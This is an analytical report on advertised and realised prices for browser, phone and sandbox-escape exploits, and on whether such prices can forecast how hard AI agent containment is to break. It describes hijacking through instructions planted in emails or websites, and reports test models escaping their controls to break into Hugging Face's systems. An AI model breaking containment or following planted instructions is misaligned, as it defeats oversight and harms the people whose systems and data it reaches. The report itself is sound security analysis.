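# What browser and phone exploit prices can and cannot forecast about the security of AI agent containment

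## What do exploit prices measure, and why compare browsers with AI agents?

An exploit price is what someone offers or pays for working code that breaks the security of a piece of software. Governments, the firms that supply them, software makers and hacking contests all buy exploits, many of them for web browsers and phones. Some of these buyers publish their offers, which have risen from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. Developers have begun to put AI agents (AI models that act through tools, for example by running code or browsing the web) behind barriers that resemble the one around a web page, but these barriers are too new to have a long price record. Anyone who wants to use browser prices to forecast how secure these barriers will be first needs to know what an exploit price measures.

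### How a browser confines a web page

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security. An exploit is working code that uses one or more vulnerabilities to get a result, such as reading a victim's files. Many flaws never yield a usable exploit. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), a study of the exploit trade that draws on about thirty interviews, explains that a researcher who finds a flaw still has to work out whether it can do anything useful, whether it works reliably or risks alerting the target, and whether it works on more than one version of the product. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, who has therefore had zero days to fix it. People in the trade also use the word for an exploit of such a flaw.

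A browser runs code from web pages written by strangers. *A new approach to browser security* (2008) appeared on the blog of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, that October, as Google was releasing the browser. It said that perfect code was almost impossible in a project of Chrome's size, and described the browser's defenses for when a flaw got through. Chrome divides its work among several processes, which are running programs with their own memory and rights. The renderer process draws the page and runs its code. Chrome strips it of nearly all its rights before it starts. When the renderer needs something from the rest of the machine, it has to go through the more privileged browser process, which checks the request against a policy and then carries it out or refuses.

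This arrangement is a sandbox, a barrier that limits what a program can reach even after an attacker takes control of it. Mozilla's *Sandbox Architecture* describes the same basic design in Firefox, which runs untrusted content in a process with few rights.

If a malicious page successfully exploits a flaw in the renderer, the attacker can run any code they like, but only inside the renderer, where they can't reach the user's files. To reach the device, they need at least one more exploit, called a sandbox escape. Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program FAQ* defines the flaw behind such an escape as one that lets malicious code run in a process outside the sandbox or circumvent the sandbox's protections. An exploit chain is a sequence of exploits that each cross one barrier, and a full chain gives the attacker control of the device. DeSombre Bernsen reports that by 2025, attackers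 often needed a chain to have any effect on a modern business-grade system.

Chrome's sandbox relies on the operating system. Its engineers wrote in 2008 that they could not protect against a flaw in the Windows security model, nor could they protect most of the files and settings that other companies' software had mistakenly left open to everyone on the machine. A sandbox like this can therefore fail because of software its builders did not write.

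Software makers also add mitigations, defences that make a whole class of flaws harder to exploit without removing each flaw. Chromium's design document, *Sandbox*, mentions one that loads the parts of a program at random places in memory, so that an attacker cannot count on where anything is. Mark Dowd co-founded Azimuth Security, which sold exploits mainly to the United States and its closest intelligence allies. In *Zero Day Markets with Mark Dowd* (2024), an interview on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, he said that with more sandboxes and mitigations in the way, a seller may have to keep five working parts up to date instead of three, and that a chain missing a critical part does not deliver what the customer wants.

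Attacks also differ in what the victim must do. A one-click attack requires a single action, such as opening a link, while a zero-click attack requires none. Dowd values a zero-click attack through a messaging app well above a browser attack because the attacker does not have to lure anyone to a website.

### Who buys exploits, and what they get for the money

Intelligence agencies, armed forces and police buy exploits to get data from other people's devices. Dowd stresses that they want access to the data and have little interest in the code itself. If they need only one file from a phone, they may not need control of the whole phone. Some buy from defence contractors. Others buy, knowingly or not, through exploit brokers, which buy exploits and resell them, mostly to governments. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* gives the example of Crowdfense, a broker in the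 United Arab Emirates that buys zero-days and sells them to a group of institutional clients.

These buyers pay for secrecy, because the product's maker will fix the flaw if it learns of it, but they do not always get exclusive use. According to Dowd, many sellers have sold the same exploit to several customers, sometimes to several agencies of the same country. Intelligence customers have begun to object, because another buyer's careless use can expose the exploit, and Dowd expects more of them to insist on exclusivity.

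A software maker, by contrast, pays a bounty for a report that leads to a fix. Prizes at contests where hackers break into products on stage are also bounties when the organisers pass the flaws on to the makers. Google states in Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* that it will not reward a flaw that the finder has also disclosed privately to third parties for any purpose other than fixing it. It concedes that brokers may pay more, but argues that they attach conditions, including the finder's silence.

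One flaw can thus give rise to several products with different prices. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics*, write the price *P* of any such product as a function of five things:

*P* = *f*(*U*, *S*, *X*, *R*, *A*)

Here *U* is the product's usefulness to the buyer, *S* its scarcity, *X* exclusivity and other operational conditions, *R* the legal and disclosure risk, and *A* the available substitutes. The function *f* is unspecified, so the formula does not predict prices and works more as a checklist. The checklist is still useful because hardly any item on it is a property of the software alone. If a government becomes more eager to read messages on a certain phone, *U* rises, and the price can rise too, even if the phone is no harder to break into than before.

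### List price, realised price, production cost and cost to break

Public discussion of the exploit trade tends to run together four different sums of money.

A list price is the maximum a broker says it will pay. The broker Zerodium, for instance, advertised up to $2.5 million for a full chain against Android phones. Dowd commented that the words "up to" matter a lot. The top price is for an ideal attack that works silently and reliably on the phones the customer cares about. A real exploit may work only on one manufacturer's models or freeze the screen for several minutes. In Dowd's experience, almost nothing that reaches a broker meets the ideal.

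A realised price is a documented payment by a buyer, and a single exploit can have more than one. A former official of the US Office of the National Cyber Director told DeSombre Bernsen that an individual researcher who does not know the market may sell a good bug for $100,000 that could cost the final customer $750,000 to $1 million. Most of the difference goes to middlemen. The amount paid can also depend on the date, because some contracts spread payments over time and stop them if the exploit stops working.

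Production cost is the labour and computing used to find a flaw and build a working exploit. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees put it at six to eighteen months of full-time work for a widely used product. Much of that work can come after the flaw is found. Dowd describes raising an exploit's success rate from about 70 per cent to more than 95 per cent on many kinds of device as slow, difficult engineering.

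Production cost limits supply, as Pesoli and colleagues point out, but does not fix the price. Suppose a firm spends $600,000 on an exploit and sells it to four agencies at $200,000 each. Each agency pays a third of the production cost, and the firm still makes $200,000. Someone who knew only the sale price would badly underestimate what the exploit cost to produce. If an eager buyer paid for exclusive rights, they could easily overestimate it.

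The cost to break is the least an attacker must spend, by any route, to defeat a system's protection. The term comes from Schechter's *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002), where it means the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in the system. A forecast about protection as a whole needs a slightly broader definition, because it must also count stolen passwords and deceived employees. Pesoli and colleagues observe that attackers switch to such routes when they are cheaper. Nobody can look up the cost to break, although it is the one of the four sums that a forecast about security needs.

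Schechter proposed using rewards to set upper and lower bounds on the cost to break a product. The price paid for a working exploit gives the upper bound. If a finder will sell one for $50,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same price, so the cost to break is at most $50,000. For the lower bound, the product's maker offers a fixed reward for every new vulnerability, repairs each one reported, and waits until the reports stop. Anyone who could have found another for less than the reward would have had a reason to report it, so the cost to break should now be at least as high as the reward. Schechter's example is the encryption company RSA, whose offer of up to $200,000 for breaking its keys set a reassuring lower bound.

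The method works in theory, but public exploit prices seldom meet its conditions. Google offers up to $250,000 for a full Chrome chain, according to SecurityWeek. That isn't a reliable floor on the cost to break Chrome, because researchers are still reporting bugs (Google paid a record $17.1 million in rewards in 2025) and a finder who can get more from a broker has a motive not to report. A broker's list price is even harder to interpret, because the advertisement doesn't show whether anyone has sold at that price. If someone sells an exploit for $2.5 million, that sum is a ceiling on the cost to break, but if nobody can supply one at that price, the true cost may well be higher.

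### What browsers and agents have in common, and what "hardening" means

Browsers and AI agents both operate behind barriers because what they run can't be trusted. A browser runs code from strangers' web pages, and an agent carries out whatever the model decides to do next, perhaps under the influence of something it has just read. Chromium's developers follow the rule "Assume sandboxed code is malicious code", which also suits agents because nobody can predict their next action with certainty. Agent containment means all the technical barriers that limit what an agent can reach, including sandboxes, network limits and permissions.

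Browsers are an attractive precedent because people have publicly priced exploits that break their barrier for well over a decade. In August 2012, Google offered a base reward of $2,000 and listed, among the work it wanted to see, an exploit that starts with the renderer already under the attacker's control and takes over the browser process, which means breaking the barrier alone (Chromium Blog, 2012). *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google quadrupled the base rates for one class of flaw after earlier cuts. The $2,000 from 2012 and the $250,000 from 2026 are for different things, so comparing them doesn't show a price trend.

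The forecast is about whether agent containment is hardening or brittle. It is hardening if the cost for a capable attacker to break it rises over years, and brittle if that cost stays low or falls. The definitions cover years because a single repair or bad month is weak evidence of a trend. They specify a capable attacker because otherwise a barrier that only discourages amateurs would count as a success.

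In these definitions, the cost is what an attacker would spend at the time, with the tools of that time. Schechter notes that cryptographers already price attacks this way, assuming the cheapest current equipment and the best known technique. A barrier can therefore become brittle without any change to its own code, because the labour of breaking it gets cheaper. Whether a cost is "low" depends on the value of what the barrier protects. In Schechter's example, a system that costs at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money, provided that the thief cannot reuse the same attack on ten or more victims. An exploit against a widely used agent product might be reusable on that many victims.

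### The outsider and the agent itself

Agent containment has to hold against two attackers, and exploit prices bear on each differently. One is an outsider who hijacks the agent. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes hijacking as an attack in which someone inserts malicious instructions into data that the agent may take in, causing it to do harm. The data can be an email, a website or a code repository, and the harm can be the theft of the user's private information, as CAISI adds elsewhere. An outsider has a budget, can shop for exploits and will compare attacking the agent with other ways of getting the same data. They may not need a sandbox escape if the agent already has permission to read that data.

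The other attacker is the agent itself, acting without an outsider's instruction. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got past the controls around them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called this an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* lists agent misbehaviour as a separate problem from hijacking, and says it happens because developers lack technical methods to guarantee reliable behaviour.

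An agent in this position does not normally buy exploits from a broker. To break out, it mostly uses the computing its operator allows it, so a list price applies only indirectly, as a hint of how much work an escape takes. The agent also starts inside the barrier, much like a browser attacker who already controls the renderer. The price of a sandbox escape is therefore a closer match than the price of a full chain, which also covers getting in. An outsider who has hijacked an agent also starts inside the barrier, but had to do the work of hijacking it first.

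## How have advertised prices for browser and phone exploits changed?

Exploit brokers long kept their prices private. Zerodium broke with this custom on 18 November 2015, when it published a price list for attacks on each product. "The first rule of [the] 0days biz is to never discuss prices publicly," its chief executive, Chaouki Bekrar, wrote, as Paganini reported in *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods* (2015). Zerodium offered up to $80,000 for an attack through Chrome and up to $500,000 for one on an iPhone. By April 2024 the broker Crowdfense was offering up to $3 million and $7 million respectively. These increases equal about 54 and 37 per cent a year, but both rates compare offers from different brokers, and the Chrome rate also compares different products. Comparisons that keep the product or the broker the same mostly show slower growth. For an escape from Chrome's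 sandbox alone, the best available estimate of price growth is about 18 per cent a year.

A published price list is an advertisement to people who can write exploits. *Zerodium reveals price list for zero-day exploits* (BetaNews, 2015) relayed Wired's view that the list might encourage more hackers to sell, because independent researchers had long complained that they could not tell what was fair without public prices. Pesoli and colleagues call such lists an imperfect guide to the market that still shows the order of magnitude of prices. But in *Russian 0day thirst traps*, the pseudonymous security researcher grugq calls attempts to interpret public prices "mostly speculation".

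The table below gives the highest price, or the range, that each buyer advertised. The browser prices are for attacks that at least run code in the browser and escape its sandbox. From 2019 on, the iPhone and Android prices are for zero-click attacks, except for Operation Zero's, which required only a full chain.

| Date | Buyer | Chrome | Safari | iPhone | Android | Messaging apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
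| 2012 | Various (Forbes ranges) | – | – | $100,000–250,000 | $30,000–60,000 | – |
| Nov 2015 | Zerodium | $80,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 | $100,000 | – |
| 2017 | Zerodium | $150,000 | – | $1.5M | – | $500,000 |
| 2018 | Crowdfense | – | – | $3M | $3M | – |
| Jan 2019 | Zerodium | – | – | $2M | – | $1M |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $1.5M desktop, $2M phone | $500,000 desktop, $2.5M phone | $3M | $3M | $1.5M |
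| Sept 2019 | Zerodium | $500,000 (last known) | – | $2M | $2.5M | $1.5M |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | – | – | $20M | $20M | – |
| Apr 2024 | Crowdfense | $1.5M desktop, $2–3M phone | $2.5–3.5M phone | $5–7M | $5M | $3–5M |
| Aug 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | – | – | $20M by text message | $20M by text message | – |

### From 2012 to 2019

The 2012 figures come from a list in Forbes. *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* (2022) repeats them but warns that they may not reflect the true market, since many of the most valuable sales probably take place among vetted buyers and sellers. Each figure is also a price range for a whole product, with no indication of how complete the attack had to be. The figures are enough to show that phone exploits sold for tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, but they are a poor starting point for calculating a growth rate.

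Zerodium's 2015 list is better because it prices parts of an attack separately from the whole. According to SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Publishes Prices for Zero-Day Exploits*, the company offered $80,000 for a Chrome exploit that combined code execution (the ability to run the attacker's code inside the browser) with a sandbox escape. It offered $50,000 for the same combination in Safari or Microsoft's browsers, and at most $30,000 for code execution alone in any of these browsers.

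Paganini gives the 2015 iPhone price as $150,000, but BetaNews, writing the day before, and SecurityWeek both give $500,000. SecurityWeek adds that Zerodium was paying five times as much for an iPhone attack as for an Android one. Every account puts the Android price at $100,000, so only the $500,000 figure fits. The $150,000 figure is most likely a mistake, and using it would more than triple the apparent rise in price.

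Zerodium raised its prices several times over the next four years. Its offer for an iPhone exploit rose to $1.5 million in 2016. In 2017 it raised its offer for a Chrome exploit from $80,000 to $150,000 and advertised $500,000 for attacks through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, iMessage and Signal, as Wccftech reported. Schneier on Security's *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising* (2019) records the next increases, in January 2019. The offer for a zero-click attack on an iPhone rose from $1.5 million to $2 million, for a one-click attack from $1 million to $1.5 million, and for a takeover of WhatsApp or iMessage from $500,000 to $1 million.

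Crowdfense's first programme, in 2018, offered up to $3 million for attacks on Apple, Android or Windows devices, which Apple World Today described as the highest public price for such tools. In 2019 Crowdfense published more detailed prices, which SecurityWeek's *Research Firm Offers $3 Million for iOS, Android 0-Days* lists. An attack through Chrome was worth up to $1.5 million on a Windows computer and up to $2 million on an Android phone. The gap was much wider for Safari, at $500,000 on a Mac and $2.5 million on an iPhone. The phone attacks also had to gain higher rights on the device, and for several of them Crowdfense required persistence, meaning the attacker keeps control after the phone restarts.

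In September 2019 Zerodium offered more for Android exploits than for iPhone exploits for the first time, at $2.5 million against $2 million. Its price for a zero-click iPhone attack did not fall that year, because it had been offering the same $2 million since January. Zerodium's announcement, which Paganini reproduced in *Android Zero-Day exploits are the most expensive* (2019), says that it cut the payout for one-click attacks. CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019), a memo from the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, reports the same September prices but says that the iPhone price had fallen by $500,000 to reach $2 million.

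### From 2019 to 2026

Zerodium's top phone prices did not change after September 2019. *Edge Under Siege*, a report from Trend Micro's TrendAI unit that compiles brokers' price lists as of early 2026, gives the firm's last known prices as $2.5 million for Android and $2 million for the iPhone. In January 2025 Zerodium replaced its website with a single page holding an encryption key. The firm is now defunct, so the longest public series of prices from one buyer has ended.

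In 2023 Operation Zero, a Russian firm that says its end user is a country outside NATO, advertised up to $20 million for a full chain of exploits against an iPhone or an Android phone. Reports differ on how large an increase this was. SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits* says the firm raised its price from $200,000, which would be a hundredfold increase. CPO Magazine treats $200,000 as the bottom of the new range. CPO Magazine's reading is more plausible because, according to grugq, Operation Zero had already offered three times Zerodium's rate for an attack on the messaging app Signal. A firm that outbid its rivals for one app probably would not have offered a tenth of their price for a whole phone.

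The $20 million offer is weak evidence of a trend. The firm's chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, said the offers might be temporary, according to Cyber Security News. 9to5Mac, drawing on TechCrunch, notes that the war in Ukraine and the sanctions that followed may have inflated Russian prices, because many researchers cannot or will not deal with a Russian company. Part of such a price would compensate sellers for legal risk, which is *R* in the formula of Pesoli and colleagues, and would not reflect how hard the phone is to attack.

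Zelenyuk also claimed that Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably paying more than they advertised and had not updated their lists. He had an interest in making his own offer look normal, but Crowdfense's next price list is consistent with his claim. A few months later, in April 2024, the company replaced its 2019 prices with much higher ones, which may reflect gradual increases over those five years. SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* lists up to $7 million for a zero-click attack on an iPhone, $5 million for Android and $9 million for a full chain that arrives by text message. WhatsApp and iMessage attacks were priced at $3 million to $5 million.

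Newer buyers have advertised large sums with even less evidence that they pay them. In August 2025, the month it was founded, Advanced Security Solutions, a firm in the United Arab Emirates, offered up to $20 million for a way to hack any smartphone by text message, according to Red Hot Cyber's *$20 million in zero-day exploits from broker Advanced Security Solutions* (2025). The firm was too new to have a public record of paying anyone. In July 2026, Krebs on Security (2026) found that the operators of IRIS C2, a Virginia startup that advertises million-dollar payouts, were two convicted felons whose recent ventures included fake intelligence companies. Anyone can advertise a large payout, so a price series built from the highest offer each year will pick up the least credible buyers.

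Crowdfense's 2024 list is therefore the most recent one from an established broker. Trend Micro still found the same prices in early 2026.

### Growth rates and inflation

The usual way to compare two prices at different dates is the compound annual growth rate, the constant yearly increase that would turn the first price into the second. If *P*₁ is the earlier price, *P*₂ the later one and *t* the number of years between them, the rate *g* is:

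*g* = (*P*₂ / *P*₁)^(1/*t*) − 1

The advertised Chrome price rose 37.5-fold, from $80,000 to $3 million, in the about 8.4 years between the two lists, a compound rate of 54 per cent a year. The iPhone price rose 14-fold over the same period, or 37 per cent a year.

Inflation explains little of this increase. US consumer prices rose by about 32 per cent between November 2015 and April 2024, or roughly 3.4 per cent a year. Adjusting for inflation lowers the annual growth in the Chrome exploit price from 54 to 49 per cent, and in the iPhone exploit price from 37 to 33 per cent.

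The choice of dates matters more, because brokers change their prices rarely and by large amounts. In March 2024 Crowdfense was still advertising $3 million for an iPhone attack, which implies growth of 24 per cent a year from Zerodium's 2015 price. The price rose the next month, which brought the annual rate since 2015 to 37 per cent. It has not changed since, so measuring to April 2026 lowers the rate to 29 per cent. For Chrome, the same change of end date lowers the rate from 54 to 42 per cent.

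The growth rate is just as sensitive to the choice of starting price. In the weeks before Zerodium published its first list, it ran a promotion offering up to $1 million for an attack on the iPhone's new operating system. Starting from that offer instead of the standing price gives growth of 26 per cent a year to April 2024.

*Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers*, a 2022 conference paper by Dellago, Simpson and Woods, reportedly estimates price growth of about 44 per cent a year. The figure is second-hand, and the average depends heavily on which brokers and products it includes, so it should not count as independent support for the rates calculated here.

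### Comparing the same product

The Chrome figure of 54 per cent has a more basic fault, which is that it compares Zerodium's $80,000 for an attack on a computer with Crowdfense's $3 million for an attack on a phone. According to Trend Micro's copy of Crowdfense's list, the $3 million covers code execution in the browser, a sandbox escape and a privilege escalation, which gives the attacker higher rights on the device. On the same list, a full chain against desktop Chrome is priced at $1.5 million. Using that price as the end point reduces growth to 42 per cent a year.

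The iPhone comparison has a similar problem, because the $7 million price is specifically for a zero-click attack, while SecurityWeek's account of the 2015 list describes a remote attack and does not mention a zero-click requirement. Crowdfense also lists $3.5 million for an iPhone attack with code execution and a sandbox escape but no zero-click requirement. If that is the closer match, the iPhone rate is 26 per cent.

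The table below includes these comparisons and others. The first group compares Zerodium's price list of November 2015 with Crowdfense's of April 2024. The second compares Crowdfense's prices about five years apart, a period in which US consumer prices rose by about 23 per cent. Where a list gives a price range, the calculations use the highest price.

| Product | Earlier price | Later price | Growth per year | After inflation |
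|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Zerodium 2015 to Crowdfense 2024** | | | | |
| Chrome, desktop to phone | $80,000 | $3M | 54% | 49% |
| Chrome, desktop only | $80,000 | $1.5M | 42% | 37% |
| Chrome, sandbox escape alone | about $50,000 (inferred) | $200,000 | 18% | 14% |
| iPhone, to zero-click | $500,000 | $7M | 37% | 33% |
| iPhone, no zero-click condition | $500,000 | $3.5M | 26% | 22% |
| Virtual machine escape | $50,000 | $500,000 | 32% | 27% |
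| **Crowdfense 2019 to Crowdfense 2024** | | | | |
| Chrome on desktop | $1.5M | $1.5M | 0% | −4% |
| Chrome on Android | $2M | $3M | 8% | 4% |
| Safari on iPhone | $2.5M | $3.5M | 7% | 3% |
| Android, zero-click | $3M | $5M | 11% | 6% |
| iPhone, zero-click | $3M | $7M | 18% | 14% |
| Messaging apps, zero-click | $1.5M | $5M | 27% | 22% |

Every rate in the second group is lower than the headline rates for Chrome and the iPhone. One reason is that the headline rates switch from Zerodium's prices to Crowdfense's, which were higher even in the same year. In 2019, Crowdfense offered $3 million for a zero-click iPhone attack, while Zerodium offered $2 million. For Chrome on a desktop, the offers appear to have been $1.5 million from Crowdfense and $500,000 from Zerodium.

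Statisticians who compile price indices face the same difficulty when a shop closes or a product disappears. They deal with it by linking, which means measuring growth within each series and multiplying the results. Zerodium's iPhone price rose fourfold between 2015 and 2019, and Crowdfense's rose 2.33-fold between 2019 and 2024. Linking the two gives a 9.3-fold rise, or 31 per cent a year instead of 37.

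For desktop Chrome, linking makes a much bigger difference. Zerodium's price rose 6.25-fold, from $80,000 to $500,000, while Crowdfense's did not change. The linked rate is 24 per cent a year, or 20 after inflation, less than half the headline figure. This assumes that Zerodium's last known Chrome price was already in force in 2019, like the phone prices listed with it. If Zerodium set it later, the calculation puts some of the growth in the wrong period.

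In the second group, the rates of price increase for zero-click phone attacks and Chrome on Android may be too low. Crowdfense required persistence for both in 2019, but the published summaries of its 2024 list don't mention that condition. If Crowdfense dropped it, sellers now get more money for less work. The messaging figure is also approximate, because the 2019 offer covered messaging and text-message apps as a group, while the 2024 offer names WhatsApp and iMessage.

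Most of the growth after 2019 was in prices for phone and messaging exploits. Crowdfense's desktop Chrome price stayed at $1.5 million and so lost nearly a fifth of its value to inflation. 9to5Mac wrote that the broker's prices had all increased since 2019, which is true of the phone and messaging prices it was discussing but not of desktop Chrome. Crowdfense revised its list and more than doubled the iPhone price, so an outdated list doesn't easily explain the unchanged Chrome price. The broker either saw no need to pay more for desktop Chrome attacks or did not want them enough to raise its offer.

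### The price of the sandbox alone

An agent starts inside its barrier, so the closest match on a broker's price list is a sandbox escape without the rest of the exploit chain. In 2024, Crowdfense offered $200,000 for a sandbox escape in Chrome and $300,000 to $400,000 for one in Safari (Paganini, *Crowdfense is offering a larger 30M USD exploit acquisition program*, 2024).

The reports of Zerodium's 2015 list give no separate price for a Chrome escape, but the other prices suggest one roughly. Code execution was worth $30,000 alone and $80,000 with an escape, so the escape added $50,000. The $200,000 in the 2024 list is four times that, a rise of 18 per cent a year. This estimate is fragile because it treats the value an escape added to a chain as the price of an escape sold by itself, and because Paganini's copy of the 2024 list does not specify whether the $200,000 applies to desktop Chrome,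 the phone version or both.

The 2024 prices suggest that this distinction matters. Code execution in Chrome and a sandbox escape are each worth $200,000, and Trend Micro's copy of the list has privilege escalation on Windows at $100,000. The three parts would cost $500,000 separately, but a full chain against desktop Chrome is worth $1.5 million, about three times as much. Crowdfense nevertheless promises to price partial chains "proportionally".

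| Part of an attack on desktop Chrome | Crowdfense price, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Code execution without an escape | $200,000 |
| Sandbox escape | $200,000 |
| Privilege escalation on Windows | $100,000 |
| Sum of the parts | $500,000 |
| Full chain | $1.5M |

A government client can do little with an escape if it has no way into the browser, so a low price for the escape may reflect its limited use to that client more than how easy it is to produce. The extra million for a complete chain presumably pays for parts that work together reliably, and for removing the broker's risk of never finding the missing part. The $3 million headline price is therefore more than the market pays for defeating Chrome's sandbox alone, and doing so could cost someone more than $200,000.

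Brokers also list separate prices for escapes from virtual machines, which are simulated computers that isolate the software inside them from the real machine. Zerodium offered up to $50,000 for one in 2015. In March 2019 it offered up to $500,000 for attacks on VMware ESXi and Microsoft's Hyper-V, two widely used systems for running virtual machines, as Paganini notes. Trend Micro lists the same $500,000 for an escape from either system under Crowdfense's 2024 programme.

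The advertised price of a virtual machine escape rose tenfold in a little over three years, then stayed the same for the next five, as far as the two lists show. The table's average of 32 per cent a year does not show this change. Crowdfense has generally offered more than Zerodium for the same thing, so an equal price in 2024 could even mean that the market had weakened. Extending the 2015–2019 trend would have predicted a price of more than $15 million by April 2024.

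## What do buyers actually pay?

Few exploit sales are on public record, and most of the recorded prices are far below what brokers advertise today. Operation Zero offered up to $20 million for a phone attack, but its largest known contract was for $2 million, and the seller may not have received all of it. The evidence comes from one seller's own account, a leak of company emails, press reports and a criminal case. These sources cover deals that somebody exposed, so they probably miss the most discreet buyers and sellers.

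| Date | Goods | Asking price | Agreed or paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2006 | Flaw in server software | $80,000 | $50,000 |
| 2007 | Flaw in PowerPoint | – | Nothing (deal at $12,000 collapsed) |
| 2012 | iPhone exploit | – | $250,000 |
| 2013–2015 | Three Flash exploits, non-exclusive | – | $45,000, $40,000, $39,000 |
| 2014 | Adobe Reader exploit | $100,000 | $80,500 |
| 2016 | Unlocking one iPhone 5C | – | $900,000 (reported) |
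| 2022–2025 | Eight stolen tools | – | About $4M agreed, at least $1.3M paid |

### A lone seller and a leaked archive

In the summer of 2005, the security researcher Charlie Miller found a flaw in a common type of server software. Five months later he offered it to a US government agency for $80,000, and the agency agreed at once (Greenberg, 2007, *Now you can SELL security flaw*). That price depended on the exploit working against a particular version of Linux. Miller eventually took $50,000 without that condition, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an unsigned compilation that cites his paper. Another agency had offered $10,000 for the same flaw. *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) reports that the security firm iDefense was openly offering $16,000 to $24,000 per flaw in comparable software.

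Miller's second attempt, to sell a PowerPoint flaw for a friend, went worse. He guessed that a company might pay $20,000 and a government agency perhaps $50,000. He negotiated one company up to $12,000, but Microsoft released a fix before he could close the deal (The Register, *Zero-day sales not 'fair'*, 2007).

The email archive of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments, leaked in 2015. Tsyrklevich used the emails to reconstruct the company's purchases in *Hacking Team*. Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer, sold the company three exploits for Flash, a browser plug-in, for about $40,000 each. Adobe, the maker of Flash, fixed the third flaw within a month, and Toropov supplied a replacement for free, so Hacking Team got two exploits for $39,000. It also bought an exploit for Adobe Reader from the broker Netragard for about a fifth less than the asking price.

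Many other offers in the archive did not lead to a sale. Hacking Team negotiated one Windows exploit down from $150,000 to $95,000, but the emails stop before testing began, and the broker later listed the exploit as still available. The 2026 compilation nevertheless lists the $95,000 as a confirmed sale, which shows how easily a negotiated price can be mistaken for one that was paid.

Hacking Team was also a poor customer by the standards of the trade. Many suppliers sold only to governments, and the French firm VUPEN told it that good exploits cost about $100,000 each and were not worth selling to its clients for $50,000. Netragard's founder said that an exclusive iPhone exploit could cost more than $1 million. That is at least twice what Zerodium offered researchers for one in November 2015. Middlemen's margins could explain the gap.

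One arrangement in the emails comes close to giving a price for a sandbox escape alone. In 2014 Hacking Team hired Eugene Ching, a researcher in Singapore, for about $60,000 a year. Ching turned a Windows flaw he had already found into an exploit that worked from inside the sandboxes of Chrome and Internet Explorer. He was ready to deliver it after about eight months and received a bonus of about $20,000. If his salary accrued evenly, eight months' pay plus the bonus cost Hacking Team roughly $60,000, close to the $50,000 that Zerodium's list implied for a Chrome escape later that year. According to Netragard's catalogue in 2014, a sandbox bypass used with a Flash exploit had sold separately for $120,000, without exclusivity.

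### The San Bernardino iPhone

After the December 2015 mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, the FBI wanted to unlock an iPhone 5C that one of the attackers had used. Apple refused to write software to do this. In March 2016 the FBI got in with help from an outside firm, which the Washington Post identified five years later as Azimuth, Mark Dowd's company. The payment is usually given as $900,000, a figure that *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* credits to the Post. But in 2016 James Comey, then the FBI's director, hinted at a sum that reporters calculated to be at least $1.3 million, so even the usual figure is uncertain.

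The FBI already had the phone and didn't need a remote attack, yet it reportedly paid nearly twice what Zerodium was then advertising for one. The FBI was an end customer with an urgent case and a single device to open, whereas Zerodium was buying exploits to resell. The payment is good evidence of what access was worth to the FBI that month, but not of how hard iPhones were to break into.

### Eight stolen tools for $1.3 million

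Peter Williams became general manager of Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris that was formed partly from Azimuth. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight hacking tools from Trenchant and sold them to Operation Zero. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that the contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and that Williams received $1.3 million. For eight tools, that averages $162,500 each, less than 1 per cent of the $20 million that Operation Zero advertised.

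The broker's $20 million offer was for a full chain, and the stolen tools may have been something less, so we can't conclude that it pays 1 per cent of its list price. The Justice Department calls the tools "cyber-exploit components", which suggests they were parts of chains. The U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) uses both "zero-day exploits" and "components", while the Treasury, quoted in MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*, calls them "proprietary cyber tools". The Justice Department has not specified which exploits they were. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, notes only that Trenchant reportedly had separate teams working on Chrome and the iPhone.

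The average also hides large differences between the tools. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) draws on a court document that gives three of the contract prices:

- about $240,000 in 2022, in a deal that Williams began negotiating more than a year before the $20 million offer existed
- $2 million in December 2023
- $500,000 in June 2025

Together these total $2.74 million. If all the contracts totalled $4 million, the other five tools averaged about $250,000. According to the court document, the $2 million price is consistent with the broker's public offer of September 2023, which a prosecutor summarised as $200,000 to $20 million. If so, Operation Zero may have kept to its price list, and Williams sold it something from the lower part of the range.

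Williams may also have been paid more than $1.3 million, since Zero Day reports that this figure covers only upfront payments. The contracts provided for later payments if the code kept working, and Williams agreed to at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. Under the June 2025 contract, he was to get $300,000 first and then two payments of $100,000 each. The last was due that September, around the time the FBI confronted him with its evidence. The buyer agreed to pay an average of about $500,000 per tool.

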